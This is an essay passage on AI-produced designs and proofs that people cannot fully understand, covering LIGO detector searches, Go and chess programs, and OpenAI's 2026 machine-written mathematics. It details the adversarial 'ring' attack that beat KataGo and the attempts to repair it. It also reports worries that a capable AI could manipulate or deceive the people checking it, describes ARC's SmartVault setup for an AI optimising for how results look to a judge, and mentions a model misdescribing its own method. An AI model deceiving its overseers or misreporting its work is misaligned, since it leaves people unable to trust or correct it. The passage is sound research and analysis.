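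A more serious omission from the main search was noise from the coatings on LIGO's mirrors, which vibrate slightly because they are warm. When Krenn and colleagues calculated this noise for their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with short cavities between very light mirrors. They raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres, which allows a wider beam that averages over more of each mirror's surface, and optimised the designs again. The all-purpose detector would still need better coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies.

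According to Caltech Experimental Gravity, some beam splitters would have to match the design to within about 0.1 per cent, though others could be off by 10 per cent. The main search left out ground vibrations and the difficulty of keeping all the mirrors aligned, and including them might change which designs come out best.

The physicists could find the problem with heat before anyone built a detector because they already had a theory of how mirror coatings vibrate. The main use of domain theory, the established theory of a design's field, is to check designs that people don't understand. This works only if the theory covers everything the design relies on.

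That condition is stricter than it sounds. Physicists knew the laws governing Thompson's chip well, but predicting its behaviour at 43 °C would have required a model of every piece of metal and silicon that affected the result, including the small irregularities of that particular chip. Nobody had such a model. Conventional chip designers avoid the problem by following rules that make most of those details irrelevant, but Thompson had deliberately abandoned those rules.

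The radio chips are in a better position, although their models have limits too. A pattern of whole pixels can't represent details smaller than a pixel. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* calls such details critical when parts of a structure strongly affect each other, and proposes using partly metallic pixels to capture them. Engineers can also make a chip and measure it, a final check that the detector designers lack because rebuilding LIGO would take far longer.

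An experiment has confirmed one of the designs from Krenn's team, though the design came from a different program and was for a much smaller instrument. The program, PyTheus, searched for a way to entangle two particles of light that had never interacted, that is, to put them into a single shared quantum state. Physicists had known a method since 1993, but PyTheus produced a simpler one that looked nothing like it. Krenn told Quanta Magazine he had been convinced it was wrong. His team then analysed it mathematically and found that it should work, and in December 2024 a group led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built it and that it worked.

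### Krenn on the human task

Krenn thinks machines can now find solutions in science that are beyond what people have managed, and that the human task is to understand what the machines have done. He expects this to become a prominent part of science. In the institute's announcement of the Urania results, which Nanowerk (2025) reprinted, he said the program had rediscovered some known techniques, but many of its tricks were still completely alien to his team.

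Understanding these designs would have practical benefits. A physicist who understands the return path for light can try it in other instruments, while a finished design is useful only to someone who wants that particular detector. Understanding also helps people judge which missing effects might matter. For example, someone who knows that a design depends on 10-gram mirrors has an obvious reason to worry about heat.

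Krenn and colleagues put all their designs in a public collection, the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo, so that other physicists could study them. In a talk on continuing the search, *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Klimesch argued that AI methods are valuable partly because their biases differ from those of human experts. Those different biases probably also make the results harder for experts to understand.

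Finding designs is getting faster. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, including Krenn and Adhikari, 2025) replaces much of the slow simulation with neural networks, as the Princeton engineers had done for radio chips. If a program can produce a new detector in hours and physicists need months to understand it, unexplained designs will accumulate in the way Zittrain fears. Physicists can at least test each design in the full simulator before they can explain it.

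## Go and chess programs stronger than any person

Programs have played Go and chess better than any person for years, and nobody can fully explain how. People have had time to learn from them and to be surprised by them.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling the last empty point next to it. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game broke with Go tradition. The program had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose that move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

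*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has passed a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. Taken at face value, that gap means the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

### How a program chooses a move

KataGo, a free program that the programmer David Wu released in 2019, works much as AlphaGo Zero did. Its neural network takes a board position and produces two main outputs: a probability for each possible next move, and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program then searches ahead from the current position, at each step following the move with the highest value of

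average winning chance so far + *c* × network's probability × √(visits to the position) ÷ (1 + visits to the move)

where *c* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well in the search. The second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried. Each pass through the tree of possible moves counts as one visit, and after a set number of visits the program usually plays the move it has visited most.

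KataGo learns by playing against itself. After each batch of games, the training program adjusts the network so that its move probabilities better match the search's choices and its estimates of the chance of winning better match the results. A better network improves the search, which then provides better examples for the network.

Nobody gives the program principles of good play, and it doesn't produce any. A user can see that a move has a 62 per cent chance of winning and which replies the search predicts, and can try another move to see how far the figure drops. But the figure comes from the network, and nobody can explain in general why the network rates one position above another. Wu understands the search and the training very well, much as Thompson understood his genetic algorithm but not the circuit it produced.

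### KataGo's blind spot

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for positions that KataGo handled badly. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights.

Their first adversary won on a technicality, getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick and started again. The second adversary exposed a more serious weakness. It led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group, then surrounded and captured it. Any Go player can see such a capture coming by counting the empty points left beside the group. Yet KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move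 before it lost the ring.

The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues judged KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo used ten million visits a move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

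Amateurs easily beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo. This also undermines the ratings, because a rating treats skill as a single number. If KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs, a program that loses to amateurs should have no chance against KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, studied the adversary's games and then won with the same idea and no computer help during play. He is one level below the top amateur rank, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board*, citing the Financial Times, reported that he won 14 of 15 games. He also beat a KataGo program on a public server after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

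For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in a 2026 match, apparently without using the ring trick. He had a two-stone advantage, and in the final game he had five hours while KataGo had 20 seconds a move, according to *World Go Champion Shin Jin-seo Defeats AI KataGo in Handicap Match*. An amateur who knew about the flaw could win even after giving KataGo a nine-stone advantage.

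### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary could no longer win, losing all 50 games in one test. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

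Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo against each new adversary. The other replaced the type of network. KataGo's network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that it had learned a local rule for judging whether a group was safe, which failed on large rings. The team therefore trained a Go program from scratch on a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. These are the results against freshly trained adversaries:

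| Repair | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries used some form of ring. Another adversary found a new weakness in the December 2023 network and could get it to give away two stones for nothing. This adversary won 91 per cent of games against KataGo at 512 visits, where KataGo still plays well above human level, but it won less often when KataGo searched further.

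The repairs did help. KataGo learned to beat any particular adversary with fairly little computation, and new attacks took more computing power than before. After the nine rounds, one new adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Still, learning to stop one ring did not reliably help KataGo stop the next, although Tseng and colleagues considered the variants about equally easy for a person to handle. People who know why the ring is in danger can apply that reason to a ring of any shape, but KataGo seems to have learned something narrower from its extra examples.

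The transformer result makes Wu's explanation less likely. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never face a strategy that none of the copies would play. They did not test this directly, and could not rule out a general weakness of deep learning. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not hold for the current KataGo.

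By 2022, KataGo had played millions of games against itself, and enthusiasts and professionals had used it for three years. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw. The arithmetic of drug trials helps to explain why this experience was a poor guide. Three million games without a certain failure would be good evidence that it happens in less than about one game in a million, but only in games of the same kind. An opponent who knows how to reach the dangerous position can do so in nearly every game. The flaw hardly matters to someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games, but a similar flaw matters a great deal to anyone whose system might be attacked, or whose conditions might drift towards the rare case by accident.

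### What Go players learned

*How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that the Chinese champion Ke Jie, after losing 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". If Kissinger's fears were right, players might have responded by copying the machine's moves without understanding them.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They had KataGo choose its own move in each position, and scored the human move as

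quality = 100 − (winning chance after KataGo's move − winning chance after the human's move)

with both chances in per cent. A player whose move left a 52 per cent chance of winning, where KataGo's would have left 55, scored 97.

The average quality of moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, the first new move in a game scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. After 2016, the gap shrank to about 0.1, while the other moves improved by about 0.6, a small gain per move that adds up over a game.

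Memorising the programs' moves would explain some of this, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory could not have helped much. When they left out the 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed improvement. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although practically every game had reached a new sequence by move 21. Players also responded better when their opponents departed from the program's preferred line. These tests make pure memorisation very unlikely, but they don't show what else the players had learned, which might be a principle they could state or only a better feel for good positions.

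A comparison over time cannot show that the programs caused the improvement. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes better evidence from a natural experiment in South Korea. Go players who had access to the new programs improved significantly, while those serving in the army, who had no access, did not. The review also reports a study in which younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

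In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied the style of professional play from 1980 to 2026. They measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depended on one another by adding stones at random and recording which areas' predicted owners changed together. The dependence rose to a peak in 2016–2019, then settled above its old level and closer to the programs' level. But the rise began around 2008, when Go programs were much weaker, so AlphaGo can't have started it.

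Professionals did not simply copy the programs' habits, either. A mixed group of Go programs tended to play further from the previous move and less often next to enemy stones, while human players had shifted slightly the other way since 2016. Human players also made more mistakes as unresolved fights piled up, so they had learned to enter complicated positions but not to handle them as well as a program does.

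### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

Go players mostly chose for themselves what to study. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract new ideas from a program and teach them. DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned chess by self-play, and its network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The team represented a concept as another list, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied

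concept · position on the chosen line ≥ concept · position on the rejected line

at every step. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A concept in this sense is a pattern that is stronger along the plan AlphaZero preferred than along a plan it considered and rejected. Some concepts worked the other way round, as things to avoid.

Most of the candidate concepts were of no use. The team kept a concept only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero choose the same moves as the full program in new positions. As a control, they trained the weaker version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. They also discarded any concept that patterns from human games could describe as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

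Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

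In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn left Black's king weaker, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. Grandmasters can follow this plan once they see it, as physicists could follow Urania's after months of work. But Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what this puzzle had in common with others on the same concept. The grandmasters seem to have learned from examples, as apprentices do. They did better than Mentzel, who watched an expert make Bologna stones and still could not make them himself.

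The chess study is too small to prove much. No grandmaster practised on unrelated puzzles for comparison, so some of the gain could have come from easier puzzles in the second round or from a general readiness to look for strange moves. Outsiders cannot repeat the work because DeepMind does not release AlphaZero. The Go study is much stronger evidence that people can learn from such programs, but the chess study gives a better idea of what they might be learning.

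### Learning from a program with a hidden flaw

Professional Go players were already improving with the help of programs like KataGo while KataGo's blind spot went unnoticed. People study a program's good moves, and in ordinary games KataGo rarely reached the positions it misjudged, so the players' improvement was no reason to think they would notice where it failed.

The studies of learning have a related weakness. Shin and colleagues used KataGo to judge human moves, and Schut and colleagues counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer. If players had learned one of a program's mistakes, these measures would have counted it as an improvement. This probably made little difference to the Go results, which cover only the first 60 moves of each game, before most large rings could form. Cerioli and colleagues checked KataGo's predictions against those of another program, Leela Zero. This was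 sensible but would not catch every error, because Pelrine beat Leela Zero with the ring attack too, according to the team's game records in *Human games*.

People found KataGo's flaw much easier to understand than its skill. Pelrine said the winning method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, in a report quoted by Slashdot's *Man Beats Machine at Go in Human Victory over AI* (2023). But a program trained to beat KataGo needed more than a million games to find the method. Such a search is possible in Go because games take few resources and the rules decide who has won. Doctors could not let a program try a million treatments on patients to find out where a medical system fails.

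## Mathematical proofs written by machines

Millions of games failed to reveal KataGo's blind spot. A mathematical proof can be tested much more strictly because a computer can check every step, and the check is just as reliable when no person has followed the argument. In 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of proofs that one of its models had written. Mathematicians soon had good reason to believe some of them but had learned very little from them.

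### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs in a formal language, where every statement has one exact meaning. Lean is the one that figures in most of the events of 2026. Take the fact that two even numbers add up to an even number. If *a* is twice some whole number *k*, and *b* is twice some whole number *m*, then

*a* + *b* = 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*)

A Lean proof has to give *k* + *m* as half of the total and cite a rule of arithmetic for each equals sign. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow by the rules.

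Only the kernel has to be trustworthy. A neural network can come up with the proof by a process nobody can trace, because the kernel will reject any wrong step. The kernel could have a bug, but it is short enough for specialists to read, and people can recheck a proof with a second, independently written kernel. A proof doesn't have to match anything outside itself, so it can't leave out an effect that matters, as Urania's simulator did. Hardwig's chain of trust ends here with people who understand the checker and the rules of logic, even if they don't understand the proof.

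They still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. Consider the twin prime conjecture, which holds that there are endless pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. Nobody had managed to prove it in well over a century of trying. Here are two ways to write it:

- **Intended:** for every *N* there is a *p* such that *p* > *N*, and *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime.
- **Written by mistake:** for every *N* there is a *p* such that, if *p* > *N*, then *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime.

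The second version is trivial to prove by choosing *p* = 0, which is never greater than *N* when *N* is zero or more. The "if" condition is then always false, so the statement is true regardless of which numbers are prime. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but it has nothing to do with twin primes. A program that searches for proofs is quite likely to find such a mistake, just as Urania found detectors that were sensitive only at the test frequencies.

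Checking the statement is usually far less work than checking the proof. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs in a 249-page document. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, points out that a reader who trusts Lean needs only to read twelve formal statements and confirm that the proofs add no unusual assumptions. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI credited the arguments to its model but took responsibility for the correctness of the results.

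### The four colour theorem and Thurston

Since 1976, mathematicians had argued about proofs that no person could check. That year, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must differ. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of regions. A computer then checked that each arrangement could be replaced by something smaller, and that any four-colouring of the smaller map could be turned into one for the original, so no map can need five colours.

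The computer ran for more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat its work by hand. In the 1990s four other mathematicians gave up on checking the original proof and produced a simpler one with 633 arrangements, which still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research, working with Benjamin Werner, verified a version of the simpler proof in the proof assistant Coq, which settled any reasonable doubt. But nearly thirty years after the first proof, mathematicians still had no proof of the theorem that a person could check unaided.

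William Thurston, a geometer and Fields Medal winner, discussed the case in his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics". He thought the controversy arose because the computer had not helped people understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was true. Thurston argued that mathematicians should judge their work by how far it advances human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of doing so.

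### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and engineers use them every day. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite within a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal system had found a flow that starts smooth but does not stay smooth.

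According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the flow is a vortex that spirals in towards a point, speeding up as it shrinks while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents working in parallel took 88 hours to find the proof, and the Lean version took another 17 hours. The result covers two of the four statements that the Clay Institute set out, and both allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Proving either one would be enough for the prize, but whether a fluid can break down without such a force remains open.

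Few mathematicians think the proof is wrong, because the Lean code passed the check, but they have struggled to understand the 166-page paper. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). He complained that it does not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

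A month later Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, reported that the paper and the Lean code contain different proofs. At one point the paper claims to control *m* derivatives of one function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The Lean code uses *m* + 5, which gives a weaker result by a slightly different calculation. Elsewhere both the bound and the argument for it differ.

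They illustrated the danger with a school-level example. The expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a false proof of this, which factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that gives −1, but the expression equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to translate the proof into Lean, it found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone told only that the proof had been "verified in Lean" would wrongly trust the original proof.

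Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch between the paper and the code therefore hardly affects confidence in the theorem. It matters to people who want to understand the theorem, because they will read the paper, which the Lean check does not cover. Anthropic's model similarly added 36 and 59 correctly but then described a method it had not used.

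### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

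About 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that some results without Lean proofs might be faulty.

Some of the machine-written proofs were wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that ruined an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others had borrowed from it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more, correcting proofs, statements and citations. The borrowed construction is a small example of Zittrain's intellectual debt, since two manuscripts failed because they relied on an unchecked result in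 a third.

Errors like this matter more as people build on the results. Suppose that 95 per cent of the unformalised proofs are correct, which would be a good record. A new theorem that relies on ten of them, with independent chances of error, has all ten right with a probability of

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If all ten had Lean proofs and correctly written statements, the risk would hardly grow at all.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the manuscripts he looked at cited other people's work better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest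 results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have binned it as a journal editor.

One manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function have a real part of exactly 1/2. It claims that none has a real part above 7/8. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* cautioned that mathematicians had not confirmed the main claims and that reviewing a major proof usually takes months or years.

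OpenAI involved outside experts more closely in its next release, on 26 October, which included a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns puzzles in which someone must choose yes or no for each of many variables so that every condition holds. It says that the time needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers had relied on it. According to Inc. Russia, three specialists, two of whom had helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, agreed to coordinate the checking. At their request, OpenAI published the proof and its Lean version at once.

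OpenAI withheld a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, has a sound mathematical foundation. A committee of five physicists wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Until they release it, other mathematicians can only rely on OpenAI's claim to have proved the result.

### What mathematicians fear losing

Thurston had once been a source of proofs that got too far ahead of everyone else. In the 1970s he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He expected other people to join in, but within a few years they were leaving. Mathematicians advised their students to stay away because Thurston was leaving little to prove. He came to think that people had wanted understanding, and he had given them theorems in papers that outsiders found very hard to read. In his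 later work he put much more effort into explaining his methods, and the field he was working in grew.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, told NPR that deeper insight into Navier–Stokes would probably give researchers new tools for understanding complicated flows. Those tools, which might lead to better models of turbulence, were the main reason to want a proof. People get most of the benefit of aspirin without knowing how it works, but engineers were already using the equations and gain little from knowing that a specially chosen force can make them break down.

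This isn't true of every theorem. If an algorithm disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a programmer might use the algorithm without caring why it works, provided it was fast enough on problems of a practical size.

Buckmaster also said that OpenAI's October release had wiped out the research programmes of many young mathematicians, as Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports. He thought some would become less willing to use AI tools or talk about unfinished work, for fear of helping a company finish it first. He and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been close to a related result, and he suspects that OpenAI knew about their approach. OpenAI denies using their work.

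More than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics went further and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Some of these complaints are about credit and secrecy, and would apply even if the proofs were beautifully written. Sutherland, for instance, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

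### Explaining the proofs afterwards

One reply is that a proof is permanent, so people can take as long as they like to understand it. OpenAI has promised clearer papers and money for workshops on major results. Gómez-Serrano thinks the Navier–Stokes proof could help his field after "some serious re-writing".

Buckmaster's own work is an encouraging example. He and Alpöge used AI to prove a similar breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and checked the proof in Lean in August. He called the AI-written proof the most horrendous he had seen and planned to rewrite it (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*, 2026). OpenAI's announcement made him publish sooner than he wanted, but he says the introduction, at least, contains all the key ideas. He could write that introduction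 because he already knew the approach, which built on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

AI can also help with the reading. Hansen's team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. When they pointed ChatGPT to the lemma that worried them, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes and gave the relevant lines of code. Finding such a mismatch is much easier than explaining a whole proof, but it is tedious work that a reader would gladly hand over.

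Lean can detect a false step in a proof, but it can't show whether an explanation helps anyone. Researchers could test that with an experiment modeled on the AlphaZero chess study. They would give one group of mathematicians an explanation of a machine's method and a second group only the original paper, then compare how well each group solves related problems that it could not solve before.

If one team needed a month for each of the 372 groups of results, the work would take 31 years, while a hundred teams could finish in about four months. Persuading people to do it may be harder, since mathematicians have usually given most of the credit to whoever proves a theorem first. The specialists checking the exponential time result asked in an open letter how the field should credit people who verify and explain AI discoveries. Some theorems may also have no short explanation. Mathematicians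 simplified the proof of the four colour theorem and then verified it, but it still has hundreds of cases.

### Certain but not understood

The alchemy comparison fails on reliability for a proof that has passed Lean's check. Homberg's recipe stopped working in Paris because it depended on a condition he didn't know about. A theorem states its conditions and holds in every case that meets them, including cases nobody has tried. Someone could still misapply the Navier–Stokes result to a fluid with no outside force, but the force is included in the theorem's statement. The Navy's casks of lime juice carried no notice that the evidence for using it came from lemons.

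The comparison fits better when someone wants to extend the result. A mathematician who wants to remove the outside force needs to know which steps depend on it and whether anything could replace them. If she can't follow the argument, she can ask a machine to search again, as Thompson did when his circuit stopped working properly on another part of the chip. The new search may succeed, and machines search far faster than they did in 1996, but she will be no better prepared for the next problem.

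An unreadable manuscript without a Lean proof is closer to alchemy. It may contain a real discovery or depend on a sign error, and readers have to redo much of the work to find out. Starkey's readers had to do the same because he left steps out of his books. Unlike them, a reader who manages to write the argument in Lean can settle the question for everyone else.

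## Designs from an AI that its users cannot check

A mathematician can accept a proof she cannot follow because a small program has checked every step. Most designs are not proofs, so people have to simulate, measure or try them. Those methods may fail for designs from an AI far more capable than any person. It might propose a machine, a drug or an economic policy, and no expert could judge whether the proposal would work or what else it would do. Nobody has built such an AI, so the evidence consists of thought experiments and a few measurements of existing systems.

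### Air-conditioner plans in the Middle Ages

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagined people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls. But if someone showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, without running it or explaining it, they would not recognise it as a solution. He used the example again, moved to the thirteenth century, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

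Suppose a medieval smith receives complete instructions and all the materials for an air conditioner. He builds a pump that squeezes a vapour, which makes it hot. The vapour flows through a coil outside the house, where it loses heat to the air and turns into a liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into a coil indoors, where the low pressure makes it boil and take heat from the room. The smith could make every part correctly and still be astonished when cold air came out. He knows that a wet cloth feels cool, but not that pressure changes the temperature at which a liquid boils.

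Yudkowsky expects a very capable AI to use facts about the world that people don't know, as in the air conditioner example. He is especially worried that it could use facts about the human mind, which people understand poorly and which is susceptible to optical illusions and hypnosis. An AI might persuade its operators to do something by a method they wouldn't understand even if they saw the plan.

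The smith can still feel the cold air, so the example does not show that people cannot judge a design once it is running. MIRI's list makes the stronger claim that people cannot tell by inspecting an AI's output whether its consequences will be good. The AI will consider options people would never think of, and the effects of its output will depend on a huge, partly unknown world. Yudkowsky argues that if people could foresee everything a plan would do, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that field.

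That standard is very high, since nobody foresees everything a dam will do either. People can also check many things they could not have invented, as the grandmasters did when they followed AlphaZero's plans. But Yudkowsky is mainly discussing a plan powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and he thinks no plan that powerful would be simple enough to check. He also assumes that the planner may be trying to deceive its checkers, which is rarely true of a dam's engineers.

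### Ants and anteater farms

The smith at least knew he wanted a cool room. An AI might have options that people could not even describe. Nobody can give an example of such an option. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 book on AI ethics, Vincent Conitzer therefore imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them.

In one of his stories, the humans get such satisfaction from killing anteaters near an ant colony that they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the nests to spear them. The anteaters eat some ants first. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is.

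Conitzer then has the ants impose restrictions on the humans, much like those people propose for AI. If the humans may only answer questions, they can tell the ants where to find food but cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus destroys the colonies. If they may only take actions that ants would recognise, they can lead infected ants away from the nest but cannot use an antifungal drug. The restrictions make the humans' behaviour easier for the ants to follow but prevent the humans from giving the help the ants most need.

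The analogy assumes an enormous gap in ability between AI and people. Conitzer acknowledges that AI might end up only a little ahead of the best human specialists, who could then still contribute to decisions. He is not confident of this, and thinks quantum physics is a sign that human understanding has limits, since people still have little intuitive grasp of it after a century. But physicists can calculate what quantum theory predicts, test the predictions and build lasers with it, while ants can't do anything comparable with the theory of disease. People might therefore be able to check an AI's design even if they never found it intuitive.

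Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that some AI decisions cannot be explained in a way that is both accurate and understandable. A complete explanation may be too long for anyone to take in, while a shorter one leaves out some of what affected the decision. He warned that people who get used to accepting an AI's answers without explanations will not notice if the answers become wrong or manipulative.

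Kissinger's essays gave no such argument for the claim that nobody could ever know. But the argument proves less than it seems to, because useful explanations are rarely complete. An engineer can explain a bridge without mentioning every rivet because she knows which details hardly matter. If an AI's decision is complicated enough, perhaps only the AI could tell which details matter, and people would have to trust it to leave out the right ones. Yampolskiy's warning is also too broad, since anyone can notice that an unexplained weather forecast was wrong. It applies best to answers whose results come too late or are hard to recognise.

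### The diamond in the SmartVault

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center described such a case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). An AI guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault, which has too many moving parts for a person to operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The AI searches many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to a human judge.

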